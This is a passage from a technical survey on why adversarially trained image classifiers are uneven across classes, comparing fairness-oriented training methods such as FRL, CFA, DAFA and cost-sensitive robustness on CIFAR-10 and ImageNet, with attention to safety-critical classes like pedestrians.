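On ImageNet, Benz and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Mostly the same classes were weak in both, but they were further below average in the adversarially trained network. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks resembled each other even more closely than the ordinary ones did, with similarities above 0.92. Benz and colleagues concluded that the pattern comes from the data. An engineer can use an ordinary model's class-wise results as a reasonable first guide to which classes will suffer, but not to how large the loss will be.

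### Similarity between classes

The leading explanation is that weak classes look like other classes. The main evidence comes from *confusion matrices*, tables with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake.

In the CIFAR-10 confusion matrix that Benz and colleagues published, cats and dogs have the lowest accuracies, and many of the mistakes are between the two. The matrix is also nearly symmetric, so the network calls dogs cats about as often as it calls cats dogs. A bias towards one of the two classes would make the matrix lopsided, so the symmetry suggests that the classes overlap. CIFAR-100 allows a further check because it has twenty groups of five related classes. Benz and colleagues found that most mistakes are within a group. For example, the network often confuses one class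 of people with another but almost never confuses people with reptiles.

Lee and colleagues found the same thing in adversarially trained networks under attack. A network that misclassifies a cat mostly chooses a similar class such as dog, and seldom an easy class such as car. This distinguishes the problem from ordinary class imbalance, where a network favours common classes. Lee and colleagues also trained networks to tell birds from one other class, either deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. With greater distance, accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank, as their theorems predict.

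A deletion experiment by Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, points the same way. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, then again without four of the weak classes, and again without four of the strong ones:

| Training classes | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Worst-class error under attack |
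|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 13.4% | 31.5% | 81.2% |
| Without bird, cat, deer and dog | 5.2% | 6.4% | 49.3% |
| Without car, frog, ship and truck | 17.8% | 32.6% | 80.5% |

Both reduced datasets have six classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference between them. Removing the cars did not improve accuracy on the worst class at all. It should have improved accuracy on cats if high accuracy on cars had been lowering it. The other deletion is harder to interpret because it removes both the weak classes and their neighbours. Lee and colleagues' experiment, which places the same cat images among different classes, separates the two possible explanations better and favours the one based on neighbouring classes.

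Images from different classes can also look alike because of their backgrounds. Sun and colleagues show a bird against a blue background, which the adversarially trained network misclassifies as a plane. Anyone listing the likely confusions for a critical class therefore has to look at the images as well as the meanings of the classes.

Similarity explains which classes are weak better than it explains why adversarial training weakens them further, since cats and dogs are close in ordinary networks too. One possible mechanism, from the mathematical models, is that an attack in effect brings the classes closer together. A competing explanation is that adversarially trained networks are uneven because they can't rely on the fragile features that an attacker can reverse. Benz and colleagues tested this by building one dataset with mainly fragile features and another with mainly robust ones,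 and training an ordinary network on each. Both networks were uneven across classes, so neither kind of feature is the sole source of the unevenness.

### How much of the gap comes from a lower average

Lower average accuracy cannot explain the wider gap between classes in the Gaussian model of Xu and colleagues, but their CIFAR-10 results are less clear. If adversarial training multiplied every class's error rate by the same factor, the gaps in percentage points would grow by that factor too, and the classes with the highest initial error rates would lose the most accuracy. In their table, the error rate grows by a factor of 3.1 for cats, 2.7 for dogs, 3.4 for cars and 1.8 for ships, so cars do slightly worse than cats relative to their initial error rates.

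In the second comparison by Benz and colleagues, the worst-class error grows proportionally more than the average error in only one of the two networks. In ResNet-56, the worst-class error grows by a factor of 3.5 and the average error by 2.8. In WRN-28-10, the worst-class error grows by a factor of 2.3 and the average error by 3.0.

Another approach is to compare models that have similar averages. The first model in this table is the ordinarily trained one from the 2026 work on margin regularisation, and the others are adversarially trained:

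| Model | Average clean accuracy | Worst or cat accuracy | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low accuracy | about 78% | 62.5% | about 16 |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 (Lee and colleagues) | 82.0% | 65.7% | 16 |
| PGD, ResNet-18 (Xu and colleagues) | 84.5% | 65.2% | 19 |
| PGD, ResNet-56 (Benz and colleagues) | 79.8% | 51.9% | 28 |

On these figures, low average accuracy could explain most of the shortfall in the two ResNet-18 models but only slightly more than half of it in ResNet-56. The comparison is rough because the models differ in design and training as well as in whether they saw adversarial images.

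Which class does worst also depends on what lowers the average accuracy. Benz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions such as frost, fog, blur and noise. Accuracy dropped, and the weakest class was dog for most corruptions but still cat under adversarial attack. With Gaussian noise, the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs. Class-wise accuracy on clean images is therefore weak evidence of how the same classes will fare in bad weather.

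The best control for measuring how much adversarial training adds to the unevenness across classes would be the same network trained ordinarily, with its average accuracy lowered by other means to match. Strong regularisation would be a natural choice, because in the linear models a larger radius acts like a heavier penalty on the weights. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun argued in 2022 that the effects of regularisation and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or recoloured ones) depend on the class. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) and *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) examine the problem further for augmentation. Adversarial training also uses altered copies, so an uneven effect on classes is less specific to it than the early papers on robust fairness suggest.

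The remedy for the missed cats may depend on the cause. If the weak classes do badly mostly because average accuracy is low, a more accurate robust model should also do better on them, and the clean accuracies of WRN-28-10 fit that expectation. But a better average may not help these classes if adversarial training lowers accuracy on particular classes to gain it on others.

### Training with a larger radius

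The clearest evidence of a sacrifice comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four different radii and tested them all at 16/255. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
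| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

As the training radius grows, average robust accuracy rises by 12 points and accuracy on ships by 28, but accuracy on cats and deer falls by about 4 points each. A security team that chose the radius by the average would pick the largest one and leave cats worse protected than at the smallest. The variance of robust accuracy across the ten classes triples, from 0.012 to 0.039, which raises the standard deviation from 11 points to 20. Ma and colleagues saw the same trend in average and variance with other networks, with TRADES and on CIFAR-100.

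The attack in this table is weak, however. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss, whereas PGD takes many smaller steps. The network trained at 4/255 has an accuracy of 28.9% under FGSM, but only 3.3% under PGD with 20 steps and the same test radius. Most of the images that seem to resist the attack in the first row would therefore be misclassified under a stronger one.

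With PGD, average accuracy rises from 3.3% at the smallest training radius to 23.9% at the largest, and the variance again increases, from 0.0007 to 0.0154. But a low average limits how large the variance can be. With ten classes and an average of 3.3%, the variance cannot exceed about 0.010, which is below the 0.0154 at the largest radius and would require one class to have all the correct answers. Dividing the standard deviation by the average adjusts for this limit. From the smallest radius to the largest, this ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.52 under PGD and rises from 0.39 to 0.48 under FGSM.

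Ma and colleagues' claim that a larger radius increases the variance therefore holds for both attacks, but the stronger claim that it sacrifices the weak classes rests on the single-step results. Cats are among the weakest classes, so their accuracy under PGD presumably started below the 3.3% average and could hardly fall further. A better test would use a strong attack with a radius small enough that even the weak classes keep some accuracy.

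### Cats and dogs in unequal numbers

The same floor complicates the experiments on class imbalance. Hu and colleagues tested their theory on simulated Gaussian data, MNIST digits, and the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, with one class 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as common as the other. They used a linear classifier for the first two datasets and a small two-layer network for the third, and averaged five runs for each setting. They measured the extra disparity, which is the gap in clean accuracy between the classes after adversarial training minus the gap after ordinary training.

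On the Gaussian data and on MNIST, the extra disparity grew with the imbalance, as the theory predicts. For cats and dogs, it was positive at an imbalance ratio of 2 but almost zero at 5 and 10. At those higher ratios, the ordinary network already had almost no accuracy on the rarer class, so adversarial training could not lower it further. Hu and colleagues' heavy-tailed model predicts this outcome, but their Gaussian model does not. They also found that neither too little data nor too small a network was responsible. They showed that the CIFAR images are more scattered than the MNIST digits, which fits the heavy-tailed explanation but does not prove it.

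The balanced case also departed from the theory, which predicts no extra disparity there. Hu and colleagues found an unexpectedly low value for cats and dogs, which they attributed to cats being harder to learn. Their model does not account for such differences in difficulty.

At a ratio of 10, the extra disparity is near zero because both networks misclassify nearly every member of the rarer class, so citing it in a safety case could be falsely reassuring.

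### Stronger attacks and more training data

Since about 2022, researchers have tested robust models with stronger attacks, and the unevenness has persisted. Lee and colleagues used an adaptive version of AutoAttack on ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES, averaging over three training runs:

| Dataset | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
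| CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.3% | 16.8% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
| STL-10 | 61.1% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 7.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the worst class has hardly any accuracy left under attack, although the average is about 26%. Part of this gap is due to chance, because each class has only 100 test images and the lowest of a hundred noisy scores tends to underestimate that class's true accuracy. For this reason, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports accuracy on the worst 10% of CIFAR-100 classes rather than the single worst class. On CIFAR-10, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) again finds that cat and deer are the most vulnerable classes, this time under PGD with 100 steps.

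Extra training images raise average accuracy but do not change which classes are weak. Jin and colleagues took CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained with a million extra images and trained them briefly further. This still improved accuracy on the worst class considerably, so the extra images had not removed the problem. The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from *GF-Score*, which compares 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

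### A robustness score for each class

*GF-Score* does not run an attack. It computes a score for each image from the model's confidence in the true label y and in the strongest wrong label:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

Here p_j(x) is the model's confidence in class j. A misclassified image scores 0, and an image classified correctly with full confidence scores about 1.25. A class's score is the average of g over its images. *GF-Score* presents the result as a certified measure, meaning a proven lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the model's answer.

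That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The confidences depend on a setting called the temperature, T, which makes a model's outputs sharper or flatter without changing any of its answers, so the decision boundaries stay the same. With the version of the formula used for ImageNet, lowering T towards zero pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25, however fragile the model is. A true lower bound on the distance to the boundary could not behave like that. *GF-Score* chooses T to make the ranking of models by score match their ranking by clean accuracy as closely as possible. The scores correlate with robust accuracy, so they are useful for comparing classes with little computation, but they should not be used as proof in a safety or security case.

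Cat has the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models. Dog has the lowest in the other 4, where cat is second lowest or tied for lowest. Cat is the weakest class in all the models that used extra images or synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Extra data still raises the score for cats from 0.24 to 0.34 in one pair of models listed with and without it, and narrows the gap between the best and worst class from 0.39 to 0.32.

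*GF-Score* concludes that more robust models tend to be less even. Its own table supports a more hopeful reading. Averages over the five most robust and the five least robust CIFAR-10 models, by RobustBench accuracy, are:

| | Gap between best and worst class | Relative inequality | Score of the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most robust | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Five least robust | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

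The more robust models have a larger absolute gap between classes but lower relative inequality, measured by a Gini coefficient where 0 means that all classes have equal scores. Their worst class also scores about three times as high as it does in the less robust models. As with the training radius, the gap can grow once the scores are no longer all near zero. The more robust models in this list are still the better choice for someone who needs good performance on one critical class.

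On ImageNet, relative inequality also falls as robustness rises, from 0.45 in the least robust of the five models to 0.30 in the most robust. But the results are less encouraging because the worst class scores below 0.01 in every model and zero in two of them, even though average scores range from 0.28 to 0.55.

### Vision-language models

Many newer systems use CLIP or a similar *vision-language model*, which matches images to written descriptions and so can classify objects without special training on those classes. Researchers have begun to train these models adversarially too, which can greatly reduce clean accuracy. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 59.7% to 34.9% after TeCoA, a method that continues CLIP's training on adversarial images. The new method in the same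 paper reaches 66.0%, so the loss is avoidable.

Papers on these models usually report averages over whole datasets, as *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) does. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is a partial exception, because it separates the classes used in adversarial tuning from new ones. Averaged over 11 datasets, its method's accuracy on the classes used in tuning is 71.8% on clean images and 41.8% under attack. On new classes, the figures are 53.9% and 26.3%. These results measure how well the tuning carries over to unfamiliar classes, but each is still an average over many classes.

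The dataset averages suggest that similarity between classes may matter here too. With TeCoA, clean accuracy falls by 14 points on Caltech101, a collection of very different objects, but by 25 points on a dataset of cat and dog breeds and by 29 on a dataset of flower species. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence until someone publishes the accuracies for each class.

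## Training methods that protect weak or critical classes

Training methods that narrow the gap between classes also help show what causes it. If changing one part of adversarial training raises accuracy on cats but barely changes the average, then a low average was not the only reason accuracy on cats was low. Since 2021, researchers have changed the loss weights, the radius, the attack, the objective and the labels, mostly on CIFAR-10. Nearly all aimed to make accuracy more equal across classes, which does not necessarily protect the classes whose errors cause harm.

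### Class weights and larger radii

Xu and colleagues published the earliest of these methods, *Fair Robust Learning* (FRL), together with their evidence of the problem. FRL minimises average robust error, but with two limits for every class i:

$$\text{clean}_i - \text{clean}_{\text{avg}} \le \tau_1, \qquad \text{boundary}_i - \text{boundary}_{\text{avg}} \le \tau_2$$

Each term is an error rate, and boundary error has the same meaning as in TRADES. Separate limits make it possible to correct clean and boundary error independently. Xu and colleagues set both limits to 5 or 7 percentage points and used this procedure:

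1. Take a network that has already had adversarial training.
2. Measure clean and boundary error for each class on 300 held-out images per class.
3. Where a class exceeds a limit, give that kind of error more weight in the loss for that class, in proportion to the excess.
4. Train with the new weights and return to step 2.

An alternative to step 3 leaves the weight of boundary error alone and trains the class with a larger radius, up to 16/255. Xu and colleagues also combined the two. These are their error rates on CIFAR-10 with 5-point limits, under a PGD attack at 8/255:

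| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Boundary, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no repair | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| FRL, weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, larger radii | 16.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The new weights cut the worst class's clean error by 11.3 points and raise the average clean error by only 0.5 points. The gap between the worst class's accuracy and the average on clean images shrinks from 18 points to 6.5. A robust network with an average accuracy of about 84% therefore does not have to be as uneven as ordinary adversarial training makes it. Adversarial training may not have caused the whole gap, though, since new weights might also even out an ordinary network.

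Reweighting lowers the worst boundary error only from 55.9% to 54.2%. To find out why, Xu and colleagues varied the settings for a single class, deer. When they gave its boundary error up to 4.5 times the normal weight, that error fell but the clean error for deer rose. The extra weight traded one kind of error for the other and did not make deer more robust relative to other classes. One possible reason is that the boundary term measures only how much an attack changes the network's output. A deer that the network calls a horse both with and without an attack has no boundary error, so the term does not penalize this mistake.

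A larger radius for deer, which requires the network to keep the correct answer over a wider region around each deer image, lowered the class's boundary error without raising its clean error. Average clean error across all classes was 1 to 2 points higher. On SVHN, the house-number benchmark, the combined method instead lowered average clean error from 9.4% to 7.7% and worst-class clean error from 19.8% to 12.8%.

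The limits in FRL are training targets and do not guarantee that a model will meet them on new images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the combined method with 5-point limits still leaves gaps of 9.8 points in clean error and 8.8 in boundary error. None of the published CIFAR-10 versions meets both of its limits on the test set. A safety case that used FRL would need the measured error for the class and could not rely on the limit τ.

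### Smaller radii for hard classes

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, recommended the opposite change to the radius. They trained eight networks with radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255. When robust accuracy peaked during training, easy classes kept gaining from larger radii, but hard classes got worse once the radius passed 8/255. Later in training, larger radii helped every class because they reduced *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. Wei and colleagues think this explains why FRL's larger radii help.

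Their method, *class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training* (CFA), sets the radius for class k after each pass through the data:

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

Here t_k is the robust accuracy on the training images of class k, and λ is a constant, set to 0.5 for PGD training. With ε = 8/255, a class with 30% robust accuracy gets a radius of 6.4/255, and a class with 80% gets 10.4/255. A similar rule adjusts β, the robustness weight in TRADES.

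Experiments by Lee and colleagues help reconcile the two recommendations. Larger radii for hard classes lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2% in PGD training but raised it from 21.3% to 23.6% in TRADES. In the results of Wei and colleagues, smaller radii helped PGD training more (from 20.1% to 22.8%) than TRADES (from 21.7% to 22.5%). The likely reason is that PGD training uses only attacked images. If the attacks on cats are very strong and several other classes lie close by, the network can come to classify the region around clean cat images as one of those classes. With larger radii in PGD training, the worst class's clean accuracy did fall, from 64.6% to 54.9%. TRADES prevents this by also training on clean images, as does FRL, which borrows its boundary term from TRADES.

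A simpler adjustment is to lower β for all classes. Wei and colleagues found that a larger β costs hard classes a lot of clean accuracy and gains them little robustness. Lee and colleagues give accuracies for TRADES at four settings:

| β | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 74.7% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 70.6% | 48.6% | 21.1% |
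| 6 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| 9 | 79.9% | 63.0% | 49.9% | 20.9% |

Lowering β from the common setting of 6 to 3 raises the worst class's clean accuracy by about 5 points and leaves its robust accuracy almost unchanged. Average robust accuracy drops by about a point, so a team that tunes β on that average alone would miss this option.

CFA also addresses unevenness that comes from fluctuations during training and has little to do with the classes themselves. Wei and colleagues saw worst-class robust accuracy change by nearly 10 points between successive passes through the training data, while the average changed by less than 1. In one run, the network with the best average, 53.2%, had a worst-class accuracy of 23.5%. Two passes later, the average was 52.6% and the worst-class accuracy was 28.1%. CFA therefore averages the network's weights over many passes, leaving out those in which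 worst-class accuracy on held-out images falls below 20%.

Weight averaging accounts for much of CFA's gain. With TRADES, ordinary averaging alone raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.7% to 24.2%. The class-specific radii and β values alone raised it to 23.8%, and the full method raised it to 26.5%. Published improvements of 2 or 3 points in the worst class may therefore depend partly on which saved copy of a network the researchers tested.

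### Different attacks during training

Two methods change how training generates its attacks. In *Balance adversarial training* (BAT), Sun and colleagues observe that some classes need many more attack steps than others before the network errs. A fixed number of steps pushes images of the easily attacked classes far beyond the decision boundary, where the network has difficulty learning them. BAT stops the attack on each image as soon as the network misclassifies it, then trains on that version and the last one classified correctly. BAT also adds a loss term that pulls the network's outputs on both versions towards equal probabilities for all classes, because successful attacks otherwise end in some classes much more often than in others.

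BAT looked better than FRL under PGD attack. Sun and colleagues reported a worst-class robust error of 70.3% for BAT, 76.2% for the better of two FRL versions, and 81.2% for PGD training. BAT also had a lower average clean error than PGD training. When they replaced BAT's two near-boundary images with the clean image and one from a full-strength attack, worst-class clean error rose from 25.9% to 40.8%, so stopping the attack early was important to the result.

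*FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) scores each class by the share of all errors in which the network wrongly chooses that class. Cat has a high score, but so does airplane, which is one of the more accurate classes. The method trains on *targeted* attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class, and picks the targets in proportion to these scores. Ordinary attacks mostly push a cat image towards dog, the nearest class, so they give the network little training on the boundaries between cat and other classes.

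FAIR-TAT also uses CFA's rule for the radius, so the fairest test of its targeted attacks is a comparison with CFA using PGD training. FAIR-TAT raises worst-class accuracy from 19.3% to 24.1% under AutoAttack, a strong attack not used in training, and from 68.1% to 72.0% on clean images, while average accuracy under attack falls by 0.4 points. Results on images with artificial corruptions are mixed. Compared with plain PGD training, FAIR-TAT raises worst-class accuracy from 53% to 63% in snow, but leaves it at about 45% in fog and 22% at low contrast.

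The same paper's formula for class-wise accuracy could mislead a safety engineer, because it also counts images of other classes that the network correctly does not assign to the class. In a balanced ten-class test, a class with 50% recall and as many false alarms as misses would score 90%. The published worst-class figures must be ordinary recall, because they are far below the overall accuracy and the formula could never give so low a value.

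### Training for the worst class

A worst-class objective asks for the lowest possible error in whichever class is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_k w_k R_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

R_k is the robust error of class k and w_k its weight. For a fixed network, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst class. Training on that class alone would be unstable, because a different class could become the worst after each update. *Worst-class adversarial training* (WAT), which Li and Liu proposed in 2023, therefore uses *no-regret* updates. A standard no-regret update multiplies each weight by a number that grows with the class's recent error, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Over many rounds, the average result comes close to that of the best fixed weights.

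*GF-Score* lists two later methods in this family. FAAL (2024) uses *distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the error under the worst mix of classes within a stated distance of the original mix. That distance determines how far training shifts from the ordinary average towards the worst class. CODA (2025) likewise trains against a distribution over classes.

FRL compares each class with the average, so a fall in the average can help satisfy its limits. A worst-class objective, by contrast, rewards making a strong class worse only if that helps the weakest one. But it doesn't account for how harmful each class's errors are, so if cats are the worst class and pedestrians the second worst, training focuses mostly on cats.

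### Taking weight from similar classes

*Distance-aware fair adversarial training* (DAFA), by Lee and colleagues, builds on their finding that misclassified images from weak classes are mainly assigned to neighbouring classes. It trains the network for a while, then records p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j on images of class i. Every class starts with a weight of 1. In the simplest version, DAFA compares each pair of classes and moves p_i(j) of weight from the easier class j to the harder class i. If the network gives cat images a 20% probability of being dogs and 1% of being cars, cats gain 0.20 from dogs and 0.01 from cars. The full version takes somewhat more from the easier neighbours. The total weight stays the same.

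The resulting weight W_y for the true class y enters the TRADES loss twice:

$$W_y\, L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le W_y\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

A larger weight therefore increases the penalty for clean errors in that class and enlarges the class's radius. On CIFAR-10, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.3% to 28.1% with the loss weight alone, to 23.6% with the radius alone, and to 30.5% with both. Average robust accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

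DAFA's small loss in average accuracy only indirectly supports the similarity explanation, because DAFA differs from competing methods in more than where it takes weight from. The size of the weight changes also matters. Multiplying them by 1.5 gave a worst-class accuracy of 32.0%, but doubling them reduced it to 29.3% and cut worst-class clean accuracy to 62.2%, below plain TRADES.

### Sharper labels and penalties on confusion

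Another way to treat classes differently is to change only their labels. A *soft label* gives some probability to the wrong classes, for instance 80% to cat and the rest shared among the other nine. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* first put 80% on the true class in every label, then changed this to 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% for one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the other. The average rose only slightly, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

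The full method takes its soft labels from a *teacher*, a robust network whose outputs a smaller network learns to copy. It divides the teacher's scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the label sharper. If the teacher scores an image 2 for cat and 1 for dog, a temperature of 1 gives cat 73% and a temperature of 0.5 gives it 88%. Classes on which the smaller network makes more errors get lower temperatures. A sharper label pushes the network harder towards the true class, so the effect resembles reweighting. This is further evidence that the size of the gap depends partly on how strongly training pushes each class, not only on the images.

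Jin and colleagues derived a bound on worst-class robust error that depends on the spectral norm of the confusion table, and they penalized that norm during training. The norm is larger when errors are concentrated. Suppose a three-class network has an average error rate of 10%. If the network makes all its errors by mistaking one class for one other class 30% of the time, the norm is 0.3. If every class has an error rate of 10%, split equally between the two wrong answers, the norm is 0.1. The penalty therefore discourages one frequent confusion more than the same number of errors spread evenly, but several infrequent confusions could still be dangerous if they involve a critical class.

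### Strong attacks and levelling down

Comparisons between these methods are difficult because each paper uses its own training schedule, attack and rule for choosing the final network. Lee and colleagues reran five of the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and main settings, and tested them with an adaptive version of AutoAttack. In the table, the last column is the average accuracy under attack of the nine classes other than the worst, calculated from their figures:

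| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class | Under attack, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| FRL | 80.7% | 71.3% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% |
| CFA | 76.8% | 60.0% | 48.3% | 27.0% | 50.7% |
| BAT | 86.7% | 72.0% | 45.9% | 17.6% | 49.1% |
| WAT | 80.4% | 68.9% | 47.0% | 28.8% | 49.0% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% | 51.1% |

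The worst-class figures vary by 1 to 2 points between runs, so small differences mean little. Lee and colleagues also designed DAFA, which may have given it an advantage in their tests. CFA does better on clean images in the tests by Wei and colleagues, where it lowers the worst-class accuracy of TRADES by only 1.6 points, from 67.8% to 66.2%.

BAT's advantage under PGD disappears under the stronger attack, where its worst class is less accurate than plain TRADES's. All four of its accuracies lie between those of TRADES with β = 1 and β = 3, close to what a β of about 2 would probably give. On this evidence, BAT mostly exchanges robustness for clean accuracy, which a team could do more simply by lowering β. A plausible cause is that BAT stops attacks early. *Friendly adversarial training* does too, and its worst class was also weak under AutoAttack in tests by Wei and colleagues, at 17.2%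 against 20.1% for PGD training.

FRL, CFA, WAT and DAFA keep a real gain in the worst class's accuracy under attack, but the other classes lose accuracy. Sun and colleagues criticized FRL for *levelling down*, which means closing a gap by making the better-off worse. The last column gives some support to that criticism. With FRL, the worst class gains 5.2 points and the other nine lose 3.0 on average. The gain and loss are 7.5 and 4.0 with WAT, and 9.2 and 1.9 with DAFA. None of these methods only levels down, since the worst class does improve, but a fairness score based on the gap would also improve when the strong classes lose accuracy.

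Whether such losses matter depends partly on what an attacker can choose. If the attacker can pick any class, security depends on the class with the lowest accuracy, and it makes sense to give up some accuracy on other classes to improve it. If the attacker wants to hide one particular stop sign, only the accuracy for stop signs matters, and a method that lowers it to help another class makes the attack easier. Clean errors involve no attacker, so the harm depends on how often each class appears and what happens when the system misses it.

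These methods also help much less when the worst class starts with accuracy near zero. On CIFAR-100, DAFA raises worst-class accuracy under attack from 1.3% to 2.3%. Each class has 100 test images, so the gain amounts to one more image classified correctly. FAIR-TAT reports a larger improvement with TRADES, from 1.7% to 4.8% under AutoAttack, but this is an average over the worst tenth of the classes. Even 4.8% accuracy would give little protection to a critical class.

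### Equal classes and costly errors

Equalising accuracy across classes can harm a critical class that is already fairly strong. DAFA moves training weight to a hard class from its easier neighbours, so if cyclists were the hard class and pedestrians their easier neighbour, it would move weight from pedestrians to cyclists. A worst-class objective could also reduce accuracy on pedestrians to improve a class that doesn't matter for safety. To protect a class because of the harm its errors cause, developers have to include that harm in the training objective.

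Class weights can do this crudely, by making every error on a pedestrian more expensive, and engineers use similar weights when they train detectors. But the harm also depends on what the system mistakes the pedestrian for. A *cost matrix* gives a separate cost to each combination of true class and answer. The costs here are only illustrative, since real ones have to come from an analysis of the hazard:

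| True class | Answer: pedestrian | Answer: cyclist | Answer: empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Empty road | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist carries a small penalty, because the car should brake for either, but mistaking one for empty road carries a penalty of 20. Braking for nothing is also penalized, because another car may hit the braking car from behind. Without that penalty, a network could do best by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

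Suppose network A is tested on 100 pedestrians and classifies 20 of them as cyclists and 2 as empty road. Its recall is 78% and its total cost is 20 × 1 + 2 × 20 = 60. Network B classifies 4 of them as cyclists and 8 as empty road, so its recall is 88% but its total cost is 4 × 1 + 8 × 20 = 164. B has the higher class-wise accuracy, even though it mistakes four times as many pedestrians for empty road. Class weights would not correct this, because they amount to a cost matrix in which all the errors in a row have the same cost.

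Xiao Zhang and David Evans applied this idea to attacks in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2019). With a cost matrix C, an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible causes an expected cost of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} C_{y,\,\hat y(x+\delta)}\Big]$$

where ŷ is the network's answer. An attack that turns a pedestrian into a cyclist succeeds in the ordinary sense but adds only 1 to this cost. Training cannot minimise the cost directly, because a network's answer changes in jumps. Zhang and Evans instead used a smooth loss, which in outline is

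$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} C_{yj}\, e^{-m_j(x)}\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. In the second, m_j(x) is a proven lower bound on the true class's score minus class j's score, over all permitted perturbations. If that margin is small or negative and the cost is high, the term is large, and training widens the margin to reduce it. If the cost is zero, that confusion adds nothing to the term. The permitted perturbations include zero, so the second term also discourages costly errors on clean images, whereas the first treats all clean errors alike.

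Zhang and Evans tested several cost matrices on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their method substantially reduced the costed robust error and largely preserved clean accuracy, but the proofs behind the margins limited it to small networks. Xin and colleagues addressed this limitation in *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2023). *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This allows a proof, up to a small chance of error, that no small perturbation changes the answer. Their version measures how far an image can be perturbed before the answer becomes one of the costly ones. That distance can be longer than the distance at which the answer first changes, so a network may have a useful guarantee against the dangerous confusions even where it has none against harmless ones.

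The weak point of cost-sensitive training is its cost matrix. If an engineer assigns too low a cost to a dangerous confusion, training may sacrifice accuracy there to gain it elsewhere, and the average cost will still look good because it is calculated with the same wrong number. Equalising methods avoid this risk because they don't require anyone to estimate harm, but they in effect treat all errors as equally harmful. With either approach, an engineer still has to count the dangerous confusions separately on test images, since a low total cost can hide one of them.

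## Studies on road scenes and medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from small photographs of everyday things such as cats and ships. Testing directly whether pedestrians and melanomas also lose more accuracy than other classes requires measuring the model's recall or average precision for the critical class on clean images, once after ordinary training and once after adversarial training. Several studies of detectors and medical classifiers give only averages, or only results under attack, so they support weaker conclusions.

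### Clean accuracy in object detectors

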